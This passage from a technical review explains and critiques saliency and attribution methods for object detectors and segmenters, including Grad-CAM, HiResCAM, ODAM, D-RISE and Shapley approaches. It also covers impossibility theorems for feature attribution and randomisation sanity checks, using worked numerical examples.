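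*DExT* (2022), a software toolkit, applies these pixel-level methods to three detectors. For each object, it converts the network's raw box numbers into positions in the image, then makes one map for the class logit and one for each of the four box coordinates. A developer can thus examine which pixels influenced the position of a car's left edge separately from which pixels influenced its classification as a car. When a detector has misclassified an object, the developer can explain either the wrong class or the right one. The drawback is the number of maps, since an average Cityscapes image, with about 19 people and vehicles, would need 95. *DExT* therefore also reduces each map to a simple shape, such as a polygon around the most important pixels, and draws the shapes for all objects on one picture.

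### Grad-CAM and what averaging loses

*Grad-CAM* (2016) stops the backward pass at a late layer of the network, where the feature maps respond to larger patterns such as wheels or faces. It builds on an older method, CAM, which worked only for classifiers with a particular kind of final layer. Grad-CAM gives each feature map Aᵏ one weight, the average gradient over its N cells, and adds up the weighted maps:

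αₖ = (1/N) Σᵤᵥ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵤᵥ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

The final ReLU removes negative values, so the heatmap L shows only evidence in favour of the class. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image. If the layer's grid is 7 by 7 and the image is 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is why these heatmaps look like soft blobs.

For segmentation, Vinogradova and colleagues keep both formulas and change only the target score. Their method, Seg-Grad-CAM, uses

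y = Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈M yᶜᵢⱼ,

the sum of the logits for class c over a chosen set of pixels M. They tested it on a U-Net, a network that first shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again to full size. They found layers at the coarsest point, the bottleneck, more informative than layers near the output. With every pixel of a Cityscapes scene in M and "sky" as the class, the brightest part of the bottleneck heatmap was a tree. They suggest that trees may be highly informative for predicting sky, which is reasonable, but the map alone can't confirm it.

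*Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) still uses Seg-Grad-CAM, summing the logits over the predicted polyp and taking the feature maps from the last decoder layer. According to the paper, this should highlight what contributed to the polyp's outline "rather than background artifacts". But heatmaps from layers this close to the output tend to resemble the output mask anyway, so a close fit to the polyp is weak evidence that the network used the right features to identify it.

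The averaging step in Grad-CAM can also cancel out real evidence. For example, if a feature map has two cells, both with an activation of 2 but with gradients of +1 and −1, the gradients average to zero and the map gets no weight in the explanation.

| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | +1 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM (average weight 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Cell by cell, before ReLU | 2 | −2 |
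| Cell by cell, after ReLU | 2 | 0 |

The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives a blank map. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead gives (2, −2), which becomes (2, 0) after setting the negative value to zero. Unlike the Grad-CAM map, this one shows that the first cell supported the score.

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposed this cell-by-cell weighting for classifiers. In one example, Grad-CAM makes it look as if a network recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while the HiResCAM map also marks other parts of the picture. So averaging can make a network's evidence look more confined to the object than it was, and can also erase some of that evidence.

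The loss matters more in segmentation, where people often want to explain one region. Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023), in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, point out that the label of a region in the bottom right corner is unlikely to depend on the top left corner. Seg-Grad-CAM nevertheless gives a feature map the same weight in both places. Their formula lets the user choose how much to average:

L = ReLU(Σₖ Up[Pool(∂y/∂Aᵏ)] ⊙ Aᵏ),

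where y is again the sum of logits over M, and ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. Pool replaces each small window of gradients with its mean or its maximum, and Up stretches the result back to the original grid. A window of one cell gives HiResCAM, and a mean over the whole grid gives Grad-CAM.

In the two-cell example, taking the mean over a window that covers both cells gives the blank map again. Taking the maximum gives both cells a weight of +1 and produces the map (2, 2), which credits a cell that counted against the score. Hasany and colleagues saw something similar in their examples, where maps made with the maximum kept more of the image than maps made with the mean. When they showed the network only the highlighted part, it also recovered the original mask better with the maximum version. For one picture of a bird, the mean version failed completely.

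They tried the method on three networks, with everyday photographs and abdominal CT scans. For single points and regions, Seg-Grad-CAM's maps seemed to depend little on the region being explained, whereas the new maps stayed closer to it. They compared the maps by eye on a handful of images. The new maps were often too sparse to contain all the evidence the network needed. Users also still have to choose the layer, the window size and the type of pooling. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) later applied the version without pooling to medical images, under the name Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM.

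### Explaining one detection at a time

The same averaging explains why Grad-CAM on YOLOv3 highlights every object of a class instead of only the one in the box. Suppose one feature map responds to people and has an activation of 3 at each of two pedestrians, and the target is the "person" score of the left detection. The gradient of that score is 1 at the left pedestrian and 0 at the right one, because the score depends only on features near the left box. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by that number. Both pedestrians therefore get a value of 1.5, because averaging removed the difference between their gradients.

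Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, keep the difference by giving each cell its own weight:

H = ReLU(Σₖ Φ(∂Y/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ),

where Y is one number from one detection. For the two pedestrians this gives (3, 0) if Φ does nothing. In practice, Φ blurs the gradients slightly to reduce noise, with more blur for larger objects. If the blur turned the gradients (1, 0) into (0.8, 0.2), the map would be (2.4, 0.6), and a little heat would appear on the wrong pedestrian.

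Zhao and Chan find that one object's heat map can spread onto its neighbours in crowded scenes. To reduce this, they train the detector with two added penalties, one for differences between the maps of boxes on the same object and one for similarities between the maps of different objects. They also use the resulting maps to decide whether two overlapping boxes are duplicates. This training changes the detector, so its maps are no longer post-hoc explanations of the original model.

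Y can be the class score or any box coordinate. In FCOS, one of the tested detectors, the coordinates are distances from a central point to each edge, so a larger value means a larger box. A bright region in the map for the left edge therefore marks a part of the image that moved the predicted edge outwards. The ReLU removes negative values, so the map doesn't show which parts moved it inwards.

ODAM takes about two milliseconds per detection, so a program with access to the network's internal values could explain every box in an image in a fraction of a second.

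### Hiding parts of the image

Masking methods work on any model that accepts an image and returns an output, including a commercial model with secret weights. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that they are also more intuitive, because they measure the effect of removing something directly. However, an image with black or grey patches looks unlike anything in the training data, so the patches themselves may cause part of any change in the score.

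The oldest method, occlusion, hides one square of the image at a time and records how far the model's score drops. It can miss evidence when any one of several parts is enough for the model. For example, a model might give a bicycle a score of 0.9 if at least one wheel is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Hiding either wheel alone leaves the score at 0.9, so the occlusion map is blank on both wheels, even though the model uses nothing else.

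LIME hides several pieces at once. It divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, and hides random combinations of them. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible. The weights of the linear model are the explanation. If each wheel is one superpixel and all four combinations of visible and hidden wheels count equally, the best fit is

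score ≈ 0.3 + 0.4 × (front wheel visible) + 0.4 × (back wheel visible).

LIME's linear model now gives both wheels credit, but it predicts 1.1 for the complete bicycle, where the true score is 0.9, because a sum of weights can't represent "either wheel is enough". LIME also depends on where the superpixel boundaries fall. If a boundary is in the wrong place, no choice of weights can mark the right region.

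RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, developed for classifiers, does without superpixels. It defines the importance of a pixel λ as the average score over all random masks that leave the pixel visible:

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ].

I is the image and M is a mask with 1 for visible and 0 for hidden. With N sampled masks, the estimate is

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N·E[M])) Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ),

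where E[M] is the average share of the image that stays visible. If each wheel is visible half the time, a pixel on a wheel gets 0.9, because a visible wheel always leads to that score. A pixel in the sky gets 0.7, because a quarter of the masks that show it hide both wheels. The numbers in a RISE map therefore mean little on their own, and the evidence lies in the differences between pixels. Viewers often don't see this because software usually stretches the colours to fill the range between the lowest and highest values.

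RISE draws its masks on a coarse grid, then enlarges them with soft edges and shifts them by a random amount. It doesn't hide pixels independently because scattered changes to single pixels can alter a network's score in misleading ways, and because the number of possible masks would be enormous. In one example, RISE's map showed that a classifier had predicted "cow" for a picture of sheep because of a single black sheep.

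### D-RISE, step by step

D-RISE is the version for detectors from Petsiuk and colleagues, who used it for the averaged sink maps described earlier. It has five steps:

1. Draw N random masks. The usual setting is 5,000 masks on a grid of 16 by 16 cells, each cell visible with a probability of 0.5.
2. Write each detection to be explained as a target vector, with its box, its objectness and its class probabilities.
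3. Run the detector on every masked image and keep all its candidate boxes.
4. For each mask, compare the target with every candidate and take the highest similarity as the mask's weight.
5. Multiply each mask by its weight and add them all up.

The similarity in step 4 is the product of box overlap (IoU), class similarity (cosine) and objectness. Suppose the target is a cyclist, and one mask leaves most of the rider visible but hides part of the bicycle. The detector returns two candidates. The first has an overlap of 0.8 with the target box, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.95, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684. The second, which might belong to another cyclist, has a class similarity of 1.0 and an objectness of 0.99, but its overlap is only 0.3, so it scores 0.297. The mask's weight is the higher score, 0.684.

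In step 5, this mask adds 0.684 to every fully visible pixel, 0.342 to every half-visible pixel on a soft edge and nothing to hidden pixels. A mask that hides the whole cyclist might get a weight near zero and add almost nothing to any pixel. After thousands of masks, the pixels that the detector needed have the highest totals. The overlap factor also prevents the fault that Grad-CAM had on YOLOv3, because a confident detection of another cyclist can't stand in for the target. For detectors that don't output objectness, such as Faster R-CNN, the last factor drops out.

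The main drawback is the computing time. On an Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics card in common use at the time, 5,000 masks took about 70 seconds per image with YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN. Zhao and Chan measured about three minutes with FCOS. A newer card would be faster, but the detector would still have to run 5,000 times. The same runs can be used to explain every detection in the image, so explaining twenty cars takes little longer than explaining one.

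The grid also limits the map's detail. In a 640 by 480 pixel image, each cell of a 16 by 16 grid covers 40 by 30 pixels, which may be larger than a distant pedestrian. Petsiuk and colleagues used a 30 by 30 grid for some images, but the maps had more speckles because finer masks need more samples. Zhao and Chan found that the best grid depends on the object's size.

To explain an object that the detector missed, such as the backpack mentioned earlier, the user draws a box around it, sets the objectness to 1 and gives the chosen class a probability of 1. The map then shows which regions brought the detector closest to finding the object. Gradient methods could also do this for some detectors, although Petsiuk and colleagues say they can't because they have no detection to start from. *DExT* computed gradient maps for half-trained versions of a one-stage detector that did not yet produce final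 detections. It used the output position that would produce the detection once training was complete. The same method could work for a missed object if the user can tell which output position should have detected it.

Masking can also be applied to segmentation, with a different measure of similarity. Hasany and colleagues ran RISE with 2,000 masks on segmentation models and weighted each mask by the Dice overlap between the region's outline before and after masking. This requires only the final outline, not the logits.

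Sakib and colleagues combine the two families. They compute a gradient map A_g with the cell-by-cell method and a masking map A_r by hiding the squares of a grid one at a time. They scale both to run from 0 to 1 and merge them:

A = α·A_g ⊙ (1 + β·A_r) + (1 − α)·A_r, with α = 0.65 and β = 0.35.

A pixel with the top value in both maps gets about 1.23. One marked only in the gradient map gets 0.65, and one marked only in the masking map gets 0.35. The formula gives the highest scores to pixels where the maps agree, but it gives more weight to an unconfirmed gradient result than to an unconfirmed masking result. Computing it is nearly as slow as masking alone, since masking's extra runs take up most of the time.

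### Shapley values for patches and organs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among the players of a team. In image explanation, the players are pieces of the image and the payoff f is the target score. A piece's value is the average amount it adds when it joins the pieces already visible:

φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other pieces, and n is the number of pieces. For the bicycle, the front wheel adds 0.8 if it appears before the back wheel and nothing if it appears after. The two orders are equally likely, so the front wheel's value is 0.4. The back wheel also gets 0.4, and the sky gets 0. The values add up to 0.8, the difference between the full image and the empty one.

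An exact calculation needs the score for every possible set of pieces, and each extra piece doubles the number of sets. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, avoid this with a greedy search called VX-CODE. It starts from a blank image and repeatedly adds the patch that, combined with those already added, most raises D-RISE's similarity score (without objectness). Another version starts from the full image and removes patches. In one example, the adding version marked a surfboard and the sea around it, while the removing version marked only the surfboard. Both results can be right, because the adding version looks for patches that are enough to produce the detection, and the removing version looks for patches whose loss destroys it fastest.

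Testing one patch at a time brings back the problem with the two wheels. The adding version would pick one wheel and then gain nothing from the other, so it would rank the second wheel no higher than the sky. In the removing version, taking away either wheel alone would have no effect. VX-CODE can test pairs or triples of patches instead, which would reveal that either wheel can substitute for the other. Testing pairs took 768 seconds per detection on an Nvidia RTX A6000 card, but two shortcuts cut this to 96 seconds. The search combines only the 30 patches with the largest individual effects, and it stops trying combinations once it has ranked the first tenth of all patches. The first shortcut could still leave out the wheels in the removing version, since neither has an effect on its own.

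Masking takes much more computation on three-dimensional medical scans. In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) explain a segmenter that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen in whole-body CT scans for radiotherapy planning. An average scan in their data has about 62 million voxels. The segmenter, an nnU-Net, processes each scan in overlapping blocks and blends the results, so a simple masking method would have to repeat all of this for each mask.

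A doctor first selects the part of the predicted outline to explain. The software draws a box around it, wide enough to include every voxel that could affect the result, and leaves the rest of the scan unchanged. It then divides the box into units and hides different combinations of them, called coalitions, by setting their voxels to the density of air. KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the results, much as LIME does, but weights the coalitions so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. If a coalition leaves one of the nnU-Net's blocks unchanged, the software reuses the stored result for that block.

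They compared three kinds of unit. The times are averages over eight test scans.

| Units | Coalitions | Block results reused | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole organs | 1,000 | 32.4% | 1 h 2 min |
| Regular blocks of tissue | 2,000 | 15.0% | 2 h 32 min |
| Regular blocks, split at organ borders | 2,000 | 30.2% | 2 h 3 min |

The organ version had only about nine units. Nine units have 512 possible coalitions, so an exact calculation would have needed fewer runs than the approximation used. The other two versions typically had several hundred units, far too many for an exact calculation.

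The choice of units also affects what the explanation can show. A regular block may contain part of the spleen, and a map that marks that block mostly shows the doctor that the spleen must be visible for the segmenter to outline it. Whole organs are easier to discuss, but a map of whole organs can't show which part of the liver caused the model's error.

Brioso and colleagues also tried four target scores. The first averages the logits of voxels that keep their label after masking. The second is the Dice overlap between the old and new outlines, and the third is a softer version of Dice that uses logits. The fourth penalises voxels that newly join the outline. They call these voxels false positives, but the score compares the new outline with the model's own original outline, not a doctor's, so a unit that scores badly changes the model's answer without necessarily making it wrong.

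### Transformers and models that take prompts

Most of these methods were developed when vision models were convolutional. Many newer models use transformers, which divide the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other through attention. The attention weights can be displayed directly as a heatmap, but *DExT* notes that the doubts about reading them as explanations apply here too.

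Masking methods work on transformers without changes because they don't use the model's internals. Yamauchi and colleagues ran D-RISE and VX-CODE on DETR, a transformer detector. Gradient methods need a grid of features, which Zhao and Chan took from the convolutional network that processes the image before DETR's transformer. Hasany and colleagues applied Seg-XRes-CAM to a CT segmenter whose encoder is itself a transformer, and showed a map for part of the stomach.

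Transformers call for more caution. In a convolutional network, a cell in the feature grid mostly reflects the image around it, but in a transformer, the cell over the stomach may hold information that attention brought in from the other side of the scan. A bright cell shows where the network stored useful information, which may not be where the information came from. Sakib and colleagues compared only convolutional segmenters, so their results don't show how much this matters in transformers.

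Promptable models take a prompt as well as an image, so an explanation method must either hold the prompt fixed or explain its effect too. Yamauchi and colleagues held it fixed when they applied VX-CODE to Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for objects described in a text prompt. Grounding DINO still outputs boxes with scores, so D-RISE's similarity measure needed little adaptation.

A segmenter prompted by a click, such as the original Segment Anything model, is harder to fit into this scheme because its output masks have no class names. The natural target score is the Dice overlap between the outlines predicted before and after hiding part of the image, as in RISE for segmentation. A gradient method could instead sum the output mask's logits. Both suggestions are inferred from how the methods work on other segmenters. Hiding parts of the image is a problem for click prompts because some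 hidden regions will include the point the user clicked. The model then has to outline a grey patch, and the drop in overlap reflects the disrupted prompt more than the image features the model uses to find the object's edges.

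## What can be proved about attribution methods

Many people prefer Integrated Gradients or Shapley values to simpler methods because both have mathematical guarantees, such as that the attributions of all pixels add up to a known total. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that such guarantees don't help people predict how the model's output would change if part of the image were slightly different, which is something they often use saliency maps for. Predictions based on the attributions alone may be no better than guesses.

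### Completeness, linearity and the guessing theorem

The theorem covers every method that satisfies two axioms. A method is complete if, for every model f and every image x,

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where φⱼ is the attribution of feature j (for instance a pixel), X is the baseline and E is the average over baseline images. For Integrated Gradients, which normally uses a single baseline image, this is the sum rule given earlier. SHAP, the best-known way of computing Shapley values for machine learning, averages over training examples.

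Linearity applies to models whose features don't interact, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … . It requires the method to give feature j the attribution it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. For such a model, the two axioms together require the attribution φⱼ to equal fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]. With a black baseline, φⱼ depends only on the scores at the pixel's actual brightness and at black, not on the scores at brightness levels in between.

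Now suppose a user wants to know whether the score of a pedestrian detection rises or falls when a certain pixel gets slightly brighter. The user sees the attributions and answers by any rule they like. Bilodeau and colleagues grade the rule as doctors grade a medical test. Specificity is the chance of answering "rises" when that is true, and sensitivity is the chance of answering "falls" when that is true. Each is measured on the model where the rule does worst. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "falls" scores 0 and 1. For any complete and linear method, and any rule,

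specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

so no rule beats the ones that ignore the attributions.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the pixel must be able to vary on both sides of its current value, and the baseline must include values outside a small range around that value. A black baseline doesn't meet this condition for a pixel that is already almost black. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave near the image in whatever way the user has in mind and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent piecewise linear functions exactly, so this condition should hold for practically any network used on photographs, including detectors and segmenters.

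### One pixel, three models

A one-pixel example shows why the theorem holds. The baseline is 0 (black) and the pixel's actual value is 1. The table gives each model's score at four brightness levels.

| Model | Score at 0 | at 0.8 | at 0.9 | at 1 | Attribution | Slope near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Overshooting | 0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Dipping | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

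The overshooting model's score rises to 1.2 and then falls back to 1. Integrated Gradients averages the score's slope along the path, which is 1.5 for the first 80% and −1 for the last 20%, so the attribution is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. The steady model has the same attribution. But if the pixel darkens to 0.9, the steady model's score drops to 0.9 and the overshooting model's score rises to 1.1.

Conversely, the dipping model is identical to the steady model between 0.8 and 1, yet it gets an attribution of 0 because its score at black is already 1.

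The general proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the image and any chosen attribution. With a single baseline, the construction can use a straight line from the edge of the small range to the baseline, where the score is set to give the desired difference. Two models with opposite behaviour near the image can therefore have the same attribution, and no rule can distinguish them from the attribution alone. The construction also works for groups of pixels.

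The plain gradient does distinguish the steady model from the overshooting one, since their slopes at the input are +1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a small enough change, the gradient always shows whether the score is sensitive to a feature. The guarantee holds only within that small range, which can differ for every model and image.

A positive attribution therefore doesn't establish that brightening a pixel would raise the score, nor does a zero attribution mean that the pixel is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the outcome. For the same reason that this conclusion doesn't follow, a zero attribution on an X-ray's watermark would not show that the model ignores it.

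### From the worst case to trained networks

Specificity and sensitivity describe performance on the worst model, so the theorem doesn't prove that the attributions for any particular detector are misleading. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give the right answer for a linear model. Perhaps training rarely produces networks like the overshooting model.

Another result concerns how often an attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for the local slope, across models f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline's average value of Xⁿ lies between 0.5 and 1, this happens in more than a quarter of the models, and the exact fraction depends on the baseline. The result doesn't cover a single black baseline. In that case, the attribution is a − 1 and the slope is na − 1, so the signs disagree when a lies between 1/n and 1, which happens in 15% of the models for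 n = 2 and 30% for n = 10.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five held tables of data on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalones. The other three held small pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). They trained ten networks on each dataset and took 20 test examples. To find the networks' true behaviour, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. For pictures, they did this for a sample of ten pixels.

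They then tried to tell from the attributions alone whether raising the feature would give a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They defined unusually sensitive as varying more than in 80% of comparable cases. They tested 40 cut-offs for turning an attribution into an answer.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. A suggested explanation is that networks trained on tabular data can be quite simple, so the slope at one point is a better guide to their behaviour nearby. Results were similar for changes between 1% and 50% of the range.

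These networks were trained in the ordinary way, so the failure isn't confined to specially constructed models. But the experiments have limited bearing on how people read heatmaps. Changing one of the 784 pixels in an MNIST picture usually has very little effect, whereas someone looking at a detector's heatmap wants to know about a wheel or a face. All the image models were small classifiers, and the experiments don't show whether attributions for detectors and segmenters do better for whole regions.

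### Which methods the theorem covers

The theorem applies to any single number that a network computes from the pixels, so it still applies when Integrated Gradients is used to explain a detector's class score or the position of a box edge. Other popular methods for detectors and segmenters have to be checked against the axioms one by one.

Grad-CAM fails both axioms, completeness and linearity. Suppose a feature map has two cells with activations 1 and 3, and the score is twice the first activation, so y = 2. The gradients are 2 and 0, which average to 1, so the heatmap is (1, 3). Completeness with a baseline of zero activations requires the heatmap to sum to 2, but it sums to 4. Linearity requires 0 for the second cell, which has no effect on the score, but that cell is the brightest in the map. HiResCAM weights each cell by its own gradient and gives (2, 0), which satisfies both axioms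 here. HiResCAM fails completeness when the score levels off, because the gradient is then zero even though increasing the activation from zero raised the score.

D-RISE isn't complete either. It adds up weighted masks, so going from 5,000 to 10,000 masks roughly doubles every value in the map, while the score difference that the values should add up to stays the same. RISE corrects for the number of masks but still isn't complete. In the earlier bicycle example, its values of 0.9 for each wheel and 0.7 for the sky add up to 2.5, but the scores for the full and empty images differ by only 0.8. RISE also fails linearity. If a score were 1 when the front wheel is visible and 0 otherwise, RISE would give the sky 0.5 instead of 0.

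The theorem therefore doesn't cover Grad-CAM or D-RISE, but this doesn't make them reliable. A masking method that either shows a pixel or turns it black tests the steady and overshooting models only at 0 and 1, where their scores agree, so it must produce the same map for both. RISE's masks have soft edges, so RISE also tests values in between. At half brightness the two models score 0.5 and 0.75, so their maps could differ, but a user still couldn't tell from the map which way the score moves near the original image.

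The theorem applies less clearly to the Shapley values that Brioso and colleagues computed for whole organs in CT scans. These values satisfy completeness, but the theorem needs features that can take more than a few values, and each organ is either visible or hidden. A related problem remains, as in the bicycle example, where each wheel had a Shapley value of 0.4 but hiding one wheel alone left the score unchanged.

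### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. They work out how many runs this takes. Suppose the user wants to know whether the score can rise by at least ε when p pixels each brighten by up to δ, and that the score never changes faster than L times the largest pixel change. The user tries n random alterations and answers "yes" if any of them raises the score. This test never gives a false alarm, and by their formula it detects a real effect with probability

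1 − (1 − (2ε / Lδ)ᵖ)ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each run on a single pixel has a 0.4 probability of finding the effect, so five runs find it 92% of the time. For a watermark of ten pixels, the probability per run falls to about 0.0001, and a 90% chance of finding the effect takes about 22,000 runs, or about five minutes at the speed Petsiuk and colleagues measured for YOLOv3. For twenty pixels, it takes more than 200 million runs, or about a month. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing the inputs does much better in the worst case.

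Testing the model directly is thus practical only for narrow questions. Replacing the whole watermark with a patch of grass is one alteration instead of ten independent ones, so a single run measures its effect on the score. Lapuschkin and colleagues used single alterations of this kind to confirm the role of the horse watermark.

Among the masking methods, occlusion produces the values with the most concrete meaning, because each one measures how the model's output changes when one square is hidden. A pixel's value in a D-RISE map measures how well the detection is preserved, on average, when that pixel is visible and about half the image is hidden, which few people need to know. Someone who wants to know whether a detector relies on the bicycle to detect the cyclist would do better to paint out the bicycle and run the detector again.

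Bilodeau and colleagues include RISE among the methods that have outperformed SHAP and Integrated Gradients in many experiments. They add that it has been hard to prove mathematically when such methods are reliable.

### What smoothing removes

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the speckle in plain gradient maps, which methods such as SmoothGrad try to remove, largely reflects the network's real behavior. A slight change in pixel values can sharply change the slope of a ReLU network's output, and the gradient shows this. A smoothed map in effect explains a smoother network than the one in use.

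This happens in the overshooting model, whose slope at the input is −1. If the score keeps falling beyond 1, SmoothGrad with uniform noise of up to 0.5 in either direction gives an average slope of −0.25. With noise of up to 1, the average is zero, and the pixel disappears from the map.

To measure the effect, Mehrpanah and colleagues define the expected frequency of a map,

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

where S(ω) is the share of the map's variation at spatial frequency ω. Fine speckle has a high EF and soft blobs have a low one. They then take the difference between a method's EF and the plain gradient's as a measure of lost faithfulness, which they call the explanation gap. The table gives averages over 1,000 images for a small classifier trained on Imagenette, a set of everyday photographs. All values are multiplied by 10,000.

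| Method | EF, ReLU network | Gap | EF, softened network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM lowered the frequency by about a quarter and had the largest gaps. The softened network has the same design, but its ReLUs have rounded corners. Training it this way from the start halved the frequency of its plain gradient maps. So the trade-off isn't inevitable. A developer can get simpler maps by training a smoother network, though that doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

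The gap is a narrow measure of faithfulness. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, even where it misses a pixel whose effect on the output has levelled off. The comparison also ignores where the heat is, so the heat could move from the pedestrian to a lamp post without changing the score, though Mehrpanah and colleagues list this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage. A large gap is good evidence that a method has changed the gradient map, but a small gap is weak evidence that it hasn't.

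The experiments covered only classifiers. On a pretrained transformer, SmoothGrad barely changed the frequency, from 0.222 to 0.221. ODAM's blurring of gradients in detectors is a similar smoothing and probably has a similar drawback on networks with sharp ReLUs, but these measurements don't show how large it is.

### Correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if some features are correlated. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. It is stable if the same ranking is used for every model that retraining the same kind of model might produce. It is complete if it ranks every pair of features, a meaning unrelated to the completeness axiom above.

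The proof is short. Suppose a tumour's perimeter and area carry almost the same information, and one training run produces a model that relies more on perimeter while another produces one that relies more on area. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other. If the ranking is also stable, it places the same feature higher for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models, each made of many small decision trees, on a well-known dataset of breast-cancer measurements. Perimeter and area, which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in the importance ranking between training runs 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped only 2% of the time because one feature was clearly more important. Correlation therefore makes rankings unstable mainly when the features are also about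 equally important.

A proposed remedy is to average the attributions over many trained models and report ties. Averaging 25 models still left a swap rate of 30% for perimeter and area. The rate was zero with 50 models, but only 50 were available, so the averages may have been identical.

The paper is by three self-described independent researchers, and its title page names no journal or conference, so it is safest to treat it as unreviewed. The researchers checked its 305 theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and AI agents wrote most of the Lean code. Lean can confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit real models. The central proof is simple enough to check by hand, and it is valid. Elsewhere, the paper wrongly says that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist. Integrated Gradients and SHAP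 satisfy both.

The result's relevance to images is doubtful. In one experiment on 64-pixel pictures of the digits 0 and 1, 28% of the pixel pairs had unstable rankings. But the models were again decision trees that treated each pixel as a column in a table, and the rankings were averages over the whole dataset. Such a ranking makes sense for a measurement like tumour area, but makes little sense for a pixel in street photographs, where the same position can show a car in one picture and sky in the next.

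The argument applies to the map of a single image, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and two separately trained detectors will almost certainly rank some of them differently. This is mostly harmless, since people don't read heatmaps by comparing neighbouring pixels. Correlated objects cause a more serious problem. Taps and sinks usually appear together, so one training run might produce a detector that finds sinks mainly by the tap, while another produces one that relies on the basin. Faithful maps of the two detectors should then differ. Averaging the maps would give a more stable result, but it could hide the fact that the first detector fails when the tap is out of view.

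## Tests that randomise the model

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers destroys everything it learned in training. If its saliency maps look the same afterwards, they can't have reflected anything it learned. This check doesn't require knowing what the correct map looks like.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two such tests for image classifiers. The first randomises the weights. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The new network can't have learned any real relation between images and labels, so a map that looks the same for both networks gives no information about that relation.

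### Results on image classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues took an Inception v3 model trained on ImageNet photographs and randomised it in 17 steps, from the output back towards the image, making new maps after each step. They also tested small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They compared maps using the rank correlation of pixel values (with and without their signs), the correlation of local edge directions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch and equals 1 for identical maps. All these measures averaged close to zero between real maps and random noise.

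The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the model was randomised. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. But Grad-CAM's result depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM, its maps on Inception stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation.

Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The rank correlation of signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high, and a bird was still recognisable in its map after several randomisation steps. This is probably because Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always assigns zero to black pixels, so an object on a black background remains visible even if the gradients are noise.

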